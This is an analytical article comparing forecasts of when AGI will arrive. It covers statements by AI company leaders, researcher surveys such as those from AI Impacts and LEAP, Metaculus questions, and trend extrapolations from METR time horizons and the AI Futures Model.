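Someone who thinks AI can speed up nearly all the work tenfold would arrive at Amodei's one to two years, while someone who thinks it can speed up only half would arrive at a date within Hassabis's range. Amodei explained the difference similarly, saying it came down to "how fast you close the loop on coding."

METR estimates that progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of help from AI. This supports Amodei's view that AI speeds up AI development. But doubled speed would not produce AGI by his date unless AGI was already close or the speed-up keeps growing, as he expects.

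Hassabis said a slightly slower pace would give society time to prepare. Amodei answered, "I prefer your timelines," and said that Hassabis might be right. When the moderator suggested that Amodei could slow down, he said he couldn't while US adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace.

Second-hand reports made Amodei sound more certain than he did in this session. Kahn wrote that Amodei expected models to replace the work of all software developers within a year, and half of white-collar jobs to disappear within five years. In the transcript, Amodei begins the first forecast with "I don't know, we might be," and limits the second to entry-level white-collar jobs. He also said he expects job losses to come later than the technology, because employers take time to adopt it and workers can adapt for a while by moving to other work.

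### LeCun's and Chollet's objections

LeCun objects to language models as a method. "The reason … LLMs have been so successful is because language is easy," he said at Davos, according to Kahn. Language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but there are still no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere. He thinks language models lack a world model, an internal picture of cause and effect that people use to plan. He left Meta in November 2025 to found a company that is trying to learn world models from video by predicting objects and events instead of every pixel.

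Brockman had the opposite view. He told Big Technology in the spring that OpenAI had "definitively answered" how far text models could go, and that the answer was AGI. Hassabis's view is between theirs. In an interview that CMSWire published, he rejected LeCun's view that language models are a dead end and said the only question was whether they are one key component of AGI or the only one. He told the Stanford audience he had been surprised that a model could learn language so well from the internet without acting in the world. His theory is that people who rate a model's answers pass on some of their knowledge of the physical world through their ratings.

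Astra's results count against the strongest version of LeCun's argument. It wrote programs to predict the guards' patrols in an ARC-AGI-3 maze, which shows that a language model can build a working model of a small, rule-bound world. But LeCun's examples are about kitchens and roads, where objects slip, break and behave in ways that no short program describes. Success on coloured grids doesn't refute his argument about those settings.

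Chollet objects more to the reliance on larger models than to the reliance on language. He argued that falling computing costs drove the breakthroughs of the 2010s and led people to believe that ever-larger models would become AGI, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. He judges intelligence by how well a system learns new skills, so rather than a date, he gives a condition: AGI has not arrived as long as researchers can still find tasks that ordinary people learn easily and AI does not. Astra mastered one large set of such tasks, ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended invention and of AI's ability to improve itself.

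### Forecasts whose dates have passed

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions. By September it had reached verdicts on five and marked four of those as missed, including one each by Musk, Amodei and Altman. The website deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so one success in five is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general. Its verdicts also depend on what it counts as success.

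**Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025.** He was wrong on any ordinary reading. Three months after the deadline, the best model scored under 1% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, far below the average member of the public. Models knew more facts than anyone alive, but an AI smarter than every person should not lose so badly to ordinary people at simple games. Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) reports that when someone asked Musk in May 2024 how long AGI would take, he answered "Next year."

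Speaking to the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei predicted that nine-tenths of code would come from AI in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. Intelligibberish judged that this was "not even close," because AI wrote more than 25% of new code at Google and around 30% at Microsoft. However, the Google figure dates from late 2024 and the Microsoft figure from April 2025, so neither shows what happened by the deadline. Tripling Microsoft's share in five months would have been remarkable, so the forecast very probably failed for the industry as a whole. Inside Anthropic, it seems to have come true early for some people and late for others, since Amodei described engineers who no longer wrote code when he spoke at Davos four months after the deadline.

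**Altman on agents joining the workforce in 2025.** In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Companies did start using agents, and by June he was writing that agents capable of "real cognitive work" had arrived. But they did not materially change what companies produced. At Davos the following January, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, said there was still no discernible effect on the labour market. Even Amodei thought he was seeing only the beginnings of one, in software. On METR's tests, GPT-5 was still unreliable at tasks that take a person more than half an hour, so it was poorly suited to replacing an employee.

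Altman's forecast for 2026 was more accurate. He expected systems that could "figure out novel insights," and in September 2026 OpenAI's internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. He also suggested that robots able to do tasks in the real world may arrive in 2027.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. AI Forecast Ledger counts the forecast as a miss because it grades it on employment. Employment is a fair test of Hinton's advice, which would have made a shortage worse. But it can't settle his technical claim that deep learning would read scans better than radiologists, because a hospital may need as many radiologists as before even if software beats them at one part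 of the work.

### Have the sceptics done better?

Marcus made one of the worst recent mistakes. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted that AI would make major advances in mathematics. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy," according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The Navier–Stokes proof came 14 months later, and by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Because Marcus had rejected the forecast outright, he would still have been wrong if the advances had come a year or two later.

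Marcus is doing better in his bet with Brundage, with roughly three of the ten tasks done and a little over a year left. He seems to have been too sceptical about problems with checkable answers and more accurate about films, novels and other work that needs judgment. That matches what he wrote about Astra on the day it launched.

In 2024, Chollet doubted that methods based on scaling up language models could solve his ARC puzzles, and thought that such methods had reached a plateau, though he said that experiments would provide the answer. He was right that larger models alone would make little progress, but too pessimistic about methods that built on them. Developers began training models to reason within months, and o3 solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles before the end of the year.

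Hassabis correctly forecast in January 2025 that no laboratory would reach AGI that year (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*). This was an easier forecast than Schmidt's, since it is usually right to predict that something very difficult won't happen within 12 months. LeCun's central claim is harder to grade. It could be proved wrong if a system built mainly on language models reached human level, but there is no date after which it would count as correct.

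### Do leaders gain from giving early dates?

Company leaders have a financial reason to predict that AGI will arrive soon. Investors are paying for data centres in the hope of enormous returns, and an early date makes those returns seem closer. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, says in *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off." He thinks warnings can serve the same purpose, because a company that calls its technology too dangerous for anyone else to operate makes its customers dependent on it.

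Hassabis has made a milder version of the complaint about his own industry, telling the Stanford audience that some of his peers were "way too certain" and might have other motives, such as raising money. He is not neutral himself, but Google can fund his research from its other businesses. Anthropic was raising a new funding round when Amodei spoke at Davos. He also said there that the company's revenue had grown tenfold in each of the past two years, to about $10 billion in 2025.

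Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge offered Barfield a different explanation, that people who believe in current methods are more likely to work for the companies that use them. If so, the leaders would sincerely hold views that also suit their investors. Their dates could still be too early, because people who expected slower progress would have chosen other jobs.

Incentives cannot explain every early date. Hinton gave his range of 5 to 20 years in the same week that news broke of his departure from Google, which he had left to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Incentives also don't all favor early dates. LeCun's company depends on the idea that its rivals have chosen the wrong method. According to Sanders, Altman now wants limits on how far and how fast AI may improve itself, which would restrict his own company, though Kersting might count this among the warnings he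 had in mind.

The record of past promises is more informative than anyone's motives. Todd found that what leaders promised within six months mostly arrived within six to 18 months. If they were simply inventing dates to please investors, most of what they promised should never have appeared. AI Forecast Ledger's results are harsher but compatible with this, because it marks a forecast as missed once the deadline passes, even if the event happens soon afterwards.

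If Amodei's prediction took up to three times as long as promised, his "one to two years" from January 2026 would become one to six years, or 2027 to 2032. That range includes every date Hassabis gave for AGI during 2026 except the later part of "five to ten years." This adjustment is rough and may be too generous to Amodei, because a leader who promises a coding tool in six months has often seen an early version working, while nobody at Davos had seen an early version of a machine better than people at everything.

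## What do surveys and forecasting panels predict, and how accurate have they been?

Surveys and forecasting panels draw on hundreds or thousands of people, most of whom have less to gain from an early date than the head of an AI company. Their dates for human-level AI run from 2030 to the next century, depending on who answers and the exact question. In the short-term forecasts that can already be checked, nearly every group underestimated how well AI would do on hard tests, but most were about right that the economy would hardly change by now.

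### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest-running survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. Since 2016 it has asked people who publish at the top AI conferences when machines will overtake human workers. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption.

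| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

(AI Impacts first gave the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022).)

The predicted date for HLMI moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier in the next survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys and probably account for much of the 13-year shift. The predicted date for full automation is much less stable, having moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier.

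In the 2023 survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), researchers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037. They thought AI would more likely than not be able to do several narrower tasks by 2028, such as downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help.

AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which summed up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The researchers had answered in December 2024, 21 months before publication and before GPT-5 came out.

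The researchers' forecast did not get any earlier for one hard task, solving a famous open mathematics problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In the 2023 survey, the median answer was 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In the 2024 survey, it was about 2054, according to Todd.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that the samples in such surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. On the mathematics question, however, the respondents' forecasts were far too pessimistic.

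### Why two similar questions give dates 69 years apart

The dates forecast in 2023 for HLMI and full automation are 69 years apart, and the same kind of gap appeared in 2016 and 2022. The two dates should be close together, because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too, or be very close to it.

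Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the gap between the dates, but the two sets of questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about full automation followed several about particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon. Someone who has just thought about surgery may be more aware of what is hard to automate than someone who reads the words "every task." Different respondents answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the dates.

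Forecasts also depend on the form of answer requested. AI Impacts asked some people for the years in which the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked others how likely the milestone was by certain years. The second version tends to produce later dates.

The survey's date also depends on how AI Impacts combines the answers. Each person gives only three points, so the analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's points and then average the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 30% and 25%. The average is 50%, so the survey would report 2047 even though two of the three think HLMI is unlikely by then. The median is 30%, so an analyst who used medians would report a later date.

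Adamczewski also considers how to combine the HLMI and full-automation answers. If both questions describe roughly the same event, the HLMI result of 2047 excludes answers from the researchers who gave the latest dates. A newspaper that reports only this result makes researchers as a group sound more confident of an early date than they are.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, runs a panel (LEAP) that surveys the same people repeatedly. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel began with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from AI companies. It also has 60 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

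The panel's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This definition is so strict that a system could beat nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants and still fail because it was a mediocre journalist. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an even stricter milestone, which requires AI to beat the top human performance.

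The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. It leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not, so it is not the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. Multiplying each conditional chance by 0.8 accounts for that possibility.

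| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). That is halfway between the conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so interpolating gives an overall date of about 2057. The superforecasters' overall date is also later than 2047, because their overall chance by then is only 40%.

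These figures are approximate, because the expert who gave the median probability may not have given the median date. Those who doubt that AGI will arrive this century may also expect it to come late if it does. An exact figure would require calculating a date for each expert and then taking the median.

The result is hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts surveys. HLMI covers physical work as well as office work, so it should be harder to reach than LEAP's milestone in that respect. But researchers in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, about ten years before the LEAP date, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Some of the gap may come from LEAP's requirements that the system be on sale and that most of the panel agree. The rest probably comes from differences in wording, who was asked and how the analysts combined the answers.

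The panel now expects AI to be slightly more important than it did before. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, using the statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, but 74% of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

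### Criticism of the panel's questions

Another LEAP question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that even the slow scenario is close to AGI, with AI doing much of the work of research assistants, software engineers and novelists. Someone who expected AI to stall had no matching scenario to choose, so the experts' 28% for slow progress could include people who expected hardly any progress.

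One reader replied that the slow scenario describes AI that does some of the tasks in those jobs without replacing the workers. That reading is reasonable, but if careful readers disagree about whether a scenario describes AGI, the panel's members may have too.

The institute also had to correct how it reported the answers. It had presented 23% as the chance of rapid progress, but the question asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. An expert who was certain that the evidence would be mixed and that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 23%, while seeing no chance that most of the panel would choose it. The institute changed its wording after the blogger titotal and others pointed this out, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel.

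The eighth survey's AGI question avoids that mistake by asking directly for a probability, but respondents are still forecasting what a panel will say. Specialists disagree about whether AGI has already arrived with GPT-6 Astra, so AGI could exist for years before most of the panel accepts that it does.

The wording of a survey question can change the answers enormously. *A major flaw* also cites a 2023 survey in which the institute asked about the chance of human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. People who answered in the form "1 in X," with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The effect is unlikely to be this large for AGI dates, because people find tiny probabilities especially hard to judge. But it is a good reason not to make much of a gap of a few years between two surveys.

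Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, accuses the institute in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) of calling superforecasters "bullish" about AI's ability to forecast when the full report was more cautious. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in whether machines will replace its forecasters, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

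### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and change them at any time. Since 2020, its users have been predicting when two kinds of AI will arrive. Either kind counts as having arrived only when a single system passes every required test.

The easier question is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). It sets four tests:

- Pass a fairly modest Turing test (the imitation game).
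- Score at least 90% on questions about what a pronoun refers to, which require common sense.
- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam, having trained on fewer than ten such exams.
- Learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, and explore all 24 rooms, within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

Some of these conditions fit current models poorly. For example, a model that can prove research-level theorems could fail the SAT condition on a technicality, because its training data probably includes far more than ten old exams from the web.

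Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* is harder:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test in which expert judges try to unmask the system using text, images and audio.
- Control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car from its instructions.
- Average at least 90% on the 57 subjects of MMLU, with no subject below 75%.
- Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

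According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, earlier systems were closest to passing the language and reasoning tests and further behind on robotics and coding. Systems have become far better at coding since then, so the robotics test, assembling a model car, is probably the hardest one left.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
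| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

In early 2025 the median forecast for general AI was 4 April 2030. By December 2026, after nearly two years of changes, it was 15 April 2030, only 11 days later. The community's forecast had also swung widely in the site's early years, from 2032 in August 2020 to as late as 2047 in October 2021.

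The forecasters are much less certain than a single date suggests. When the median date for general AI was November 2030, the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains why many forecasts moved later during 2025. People in the industry had hoped that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code would also make models better at work that is harder to check. By late that year, they saw that the improvement was mostly in mathematics, logic and code. Forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. The sources 80,000 Hours lists for its follow-up episode, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, include an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

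One of the earlier forecasts for weakly general AI has already failed. Its median was once 18 October 2025, according to *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a question on Manifold, a play-money betting site. One trader bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the rule that a single system must pass every test. The bet was as much about the detailed rules as about AI, and those rules affect the Metaculus dates in the same way.

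Metaculus users also forecast whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release. It didn't.

### Forecasts from 2022

The best early test of forecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI and other risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall.

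Both groups predicted AI benchmark results poorly, and the superforecasters did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to AI doing as well as it did.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
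| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong, so these mistakes are not independent. Still, superforecasters' unusual skill at judging politics and world events evidently did not carry over to AI benchmarks.

### How more recent forecasts have turned out

In October 2026 Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including those he made as a member of LEAP. His forecasts for FrontierMath and for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, were higher than most.

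| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score by end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
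| Share of work tasks done with AI by end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Researchers in 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effect on GDP and employment by now | Most forecasters: no | No |

The least accurate forecast was for mathematics. Researchers expected to wait nearly 30 years, but OpenAI's internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months after the forecast. The LEAP experts came closer. In 2025 their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. They disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least an even chance by 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

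The time horizon forecast is more revealing, because the panel made it only months before the result. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April. The experts forecast 3.4 hours by the end of December, which required the horizon to double about every seven months, roughly the pace before 2024. Before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which doubled the 80% horizon.

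By November, METR's results for the best public models implied an 80% horizon of roughly five and a half hours. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year. The median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030 among the experts and 2028 among the superforecasters. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach eight hours in about two months.

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines makes them seem to underestimate AI progress more than they do. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low as soon as AI passes it, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. Todd's own guess of $225 billion in revenue by the end of December may still turn out to be too high. The 2022 tournament is better evidence because its questions had reached their deadlines, and it also found that forecasters underestimated progress.

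Not every benchmark forecast was too low. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus users expected the best ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 to be 96.5%, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November. But by then the leading models were so close to the maximum score that a forecast was unlikely to be far off.

### Why forecasters were slow on tests but right about the economy

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points, which made a rise from 2% to 4% look trivial. He came to see it as about the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%.

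Log-odds, which make scores near the maximum easier to compare, support him. Going from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to a model's log-odds, and going from 10% to 20% adds 0.81. Going from 10% to 12% is also a two-point rise, but it adds only 0.20. A forecaster who sees a model go from 2% to 4% and expects another two points next time will therefore predict far too low a score.

The economy changes much more slowly than benchmark scores. In most years, the best simple forecast of next year's employment is close to this year's level. The same caution that led forecasters to underestimate benchmark progress therefore made them more accurate on jobs and GDP. Their accuracy on the economy is weak evidence that they understood how companies would adopt AI, since someone who knew nothing about AI would probably have made the same forecast.

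AI companies' revenue rose faster than superforecasters expected, so customers were clearly paying for the new abilities. But $100 billion a year is only about a third of one percent of the roughly $30 trillion US economy, so AI companies' sales can grow enormously before they have much effect on national statistics.

Forecasters may also agree on a number for opposite reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panelists attributed AI companies' high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble. Others expected better AI agents to let companies earn much more without hiring more people. Both groups would predict slow job growth at AI companies, but they would give very different dates for AGI.

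### What the errors imply for AGI dates

Forecasters who have taken all the evidence into account should not be able to predict which way their forecasts will change, because if they expected to move a date earlier next year, they should move it now. The HLMI date has moved earlier in every survey since 2016. This trend and the errors on benchmarks suggest that researchers' dates are still too late. The Metaculus date has moved in both directions, so its changes do not suggest that it is too late.

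It is much harder to say how far to move the dates. Solving a major mathematics problem took about 6% of the time researchers had expected. If the same were true of the 31 years between the LEAP survey and 2057, AGI would arrive in early 2028. But mathematics is about the most favourable case for current methods, because its answers can be checked.

LEAP's definition also requires AI to outperform people in every non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the occupation that takes longest. Suppose AI is ready to replace mathematicians in 2027, accountants in 2032 and head teachers in 2050. AGI would then arrive in 2050, even if mathematicians had been replaceable 20 years earlier. An early success in one field brings that date forward only if the same method works for the last occupation, or if the success speeds up AI research in general.

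Forecasters' errors on benchmarks are more relevant to the Metaculus question on general AI, because it doesn't require a system to do every job. Two of its four tests are fixed sets of questions with answers a computer can check, and forecasters have expected progress on this kind of test to be slower than it was. Better scores in mathematics and coding are much weaker evidence of progress on the other two tests, which depend on how well a machine can handle small plastic parts and whether it can fool expert judges for two hours.

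## How are AGI dates calculated from trends?

Forecasters can also calculate a date instead of asking people for one. They take a measure of AI that has grown steadily, decide what level would count as the milestone, and work out when the trend will reach it. Most of the recent calculations put the automation of AI research in 2027 or 2028. Forecasters get the growth rates from data but largely guess the target level.

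### Comparisons with the brain

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known early calculation in 2020, while working at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Nobody then had a good measure of how close AI was to human ability, so she used biological reference points to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. These "biological anchors" ranged from the computation a brain performs while a child grows up to the computation in all of evolution. She then projected when a developer could afford that much computation, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets. Her median estimate was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

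The anchors were many orders of magnitude apart, so the date depended heavily on how much weight she gave each one. Forecasters have since largely replaced the anchors with measurements of what AI can do.

### A simple extrapolation

METR's time horizons are the most common starting point. In November 2026 the best public models had a horizon of 27 hours, meaning that they completed half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. Suppose the target is a task that takes a working year, or 2,000 hours. The number of doublings needed is:

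log₂(2,000 / 27) = 6.2

That takes about 22 months at METR's latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling, or about 43 months at its original estimate of seven months per doubling.

An employer would want a success rate above 50%. METR's curve implies that today's time horizon is about five and a half hours at 80% success and about eight minutes at 99%, so a stricter standard requires more doublings. The last column below is based on a doubling time that starts at 3.6 months and gets 10% shorter with each doubling.

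| Success rate on 2,000-hour tasks | Doublings needed | 3.6 months each | 7 months each | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.2 | September 2028 | Mid-2030 | April 2028 |
| 80% | 8.5 | June 2029 | November 2031 | August 2028 |
| 99% | 13.9 | January 2031 | January 2035 | March 2029 |

The 99% row is the least reliable because it uses the far end of a curve that METR fitted mostly to much less consistent performance.

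For the accelerating trend, if the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the last, *n* doublings take:

*T* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

With *T* = 3.6 and *r* = 0.9, the total never exceeds 36 months for any *n*, so every horizon, even a million years, would be reached before the end of November 2029. That is absurd as a literal forecast, but some acceleration is plausible. Someone who can run a one-year project can probably run a two-year one, so later doublings may require less improvement than earlier ones.

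The two steady trends imply horizons of about 86 hours and 49 hours by May 2027, so they will soon be easy to tell apart if METR can build long enough tasks.

All these dates are for well-specified technical work. A model that passed the test might still be unable to teach a class or negotiate a contract.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has built a more detailed calculation. Its main early milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An automated coder is not necessarily AGI, since programming is only one kind of work.

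The AI Futures Model, which the group published in December 2025, works roughly as follows:

1. The forecaster estimates today's effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and how fast it is growing.
2. The forecaster chooses how much effective compute an automated coder would need.
3. The program simulates progress towards that level. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding, research speeds up, and better algorithms make effective compute grow faster still.
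4. The program repeats the simulation with many combinations of assumptions, which produces a range of dates.

If a new algorithm reaches the same ability with a tenth of the training computation, a developer that adopts it gets ten times as much effective compute from the same chips. The authors convert effective compute into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In August 2026 they put the leading model at 161 points and the growth rate at 15 points a year.

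The hard part is choosing the level of ability an automated coder needs. The authors originally did this with time horizons. Kokotajlo thought a model would need an 80% horizon of three years of human work. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that he cut this to one year in April 2026 because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he was then using.

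He had no measurement that could show which figure was right. In their next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and they added two alternatives, coding speed-up and revenue.

### Coding speed-up

The authors prefer coding speed-up, or "uplift," because its target is easier to define. An uplift of 2 means that engineers write software twice as fast with AI, and an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. The simplest version assumes that the useful part, uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate:

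months left = doubling time × log₂((target − 1) / (today's uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. His figures require 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

The date depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a trial with software developers, but thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic employees' estimates averaged 4 in an April survey. If Kokotajlo's other assumptions stay the same, the forecast for the automated coder is spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04 and September 2027 with an uplift of 4.

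The survey is weak evidence for the growth rate too. The authors compared the average of 4 with an earlier figure of 1.25, but that was a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also raises the questions of exactly what people were asked and how long they spent answering.

Counting code would not show how much AI speeds up researchers. In a July analysis of Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) pointed out that AI may write more than twice as much code as a person for the same result. AI may also make people more than 20 times faster at writing code that they would never have bothered to write otherwise and that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as their normal code.

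### Revenue

Revenue is much easier to measure. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index. The project extends that relationship to the revenue it would expect from a company that had just built an automated coder.

Revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers, and its growth rate varies by company. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The authors expect growth to slow and use a median of five- to sevenfold.

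The methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the methods are not independent, because the same people chose the assumptions for each and all three rely on the same estimates of how fast effective compute is growing. The authors say they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing their assumptions, but acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views.

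### How the authors' dates have changed

The group became famous for *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published in April of that year. In the scenario, an AI company fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence, both in 2027. Many readers took this as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027, but the authors later added a note that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

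The most likely year can be well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in each year after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total reaches 50%. *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland had a 2030 median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, though the group's calculation gave December 2028. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which helped produce the *AI 2027* timeline, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected, according to Longterm Wiki.

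These are the authors' medians for the automated coder:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | None |
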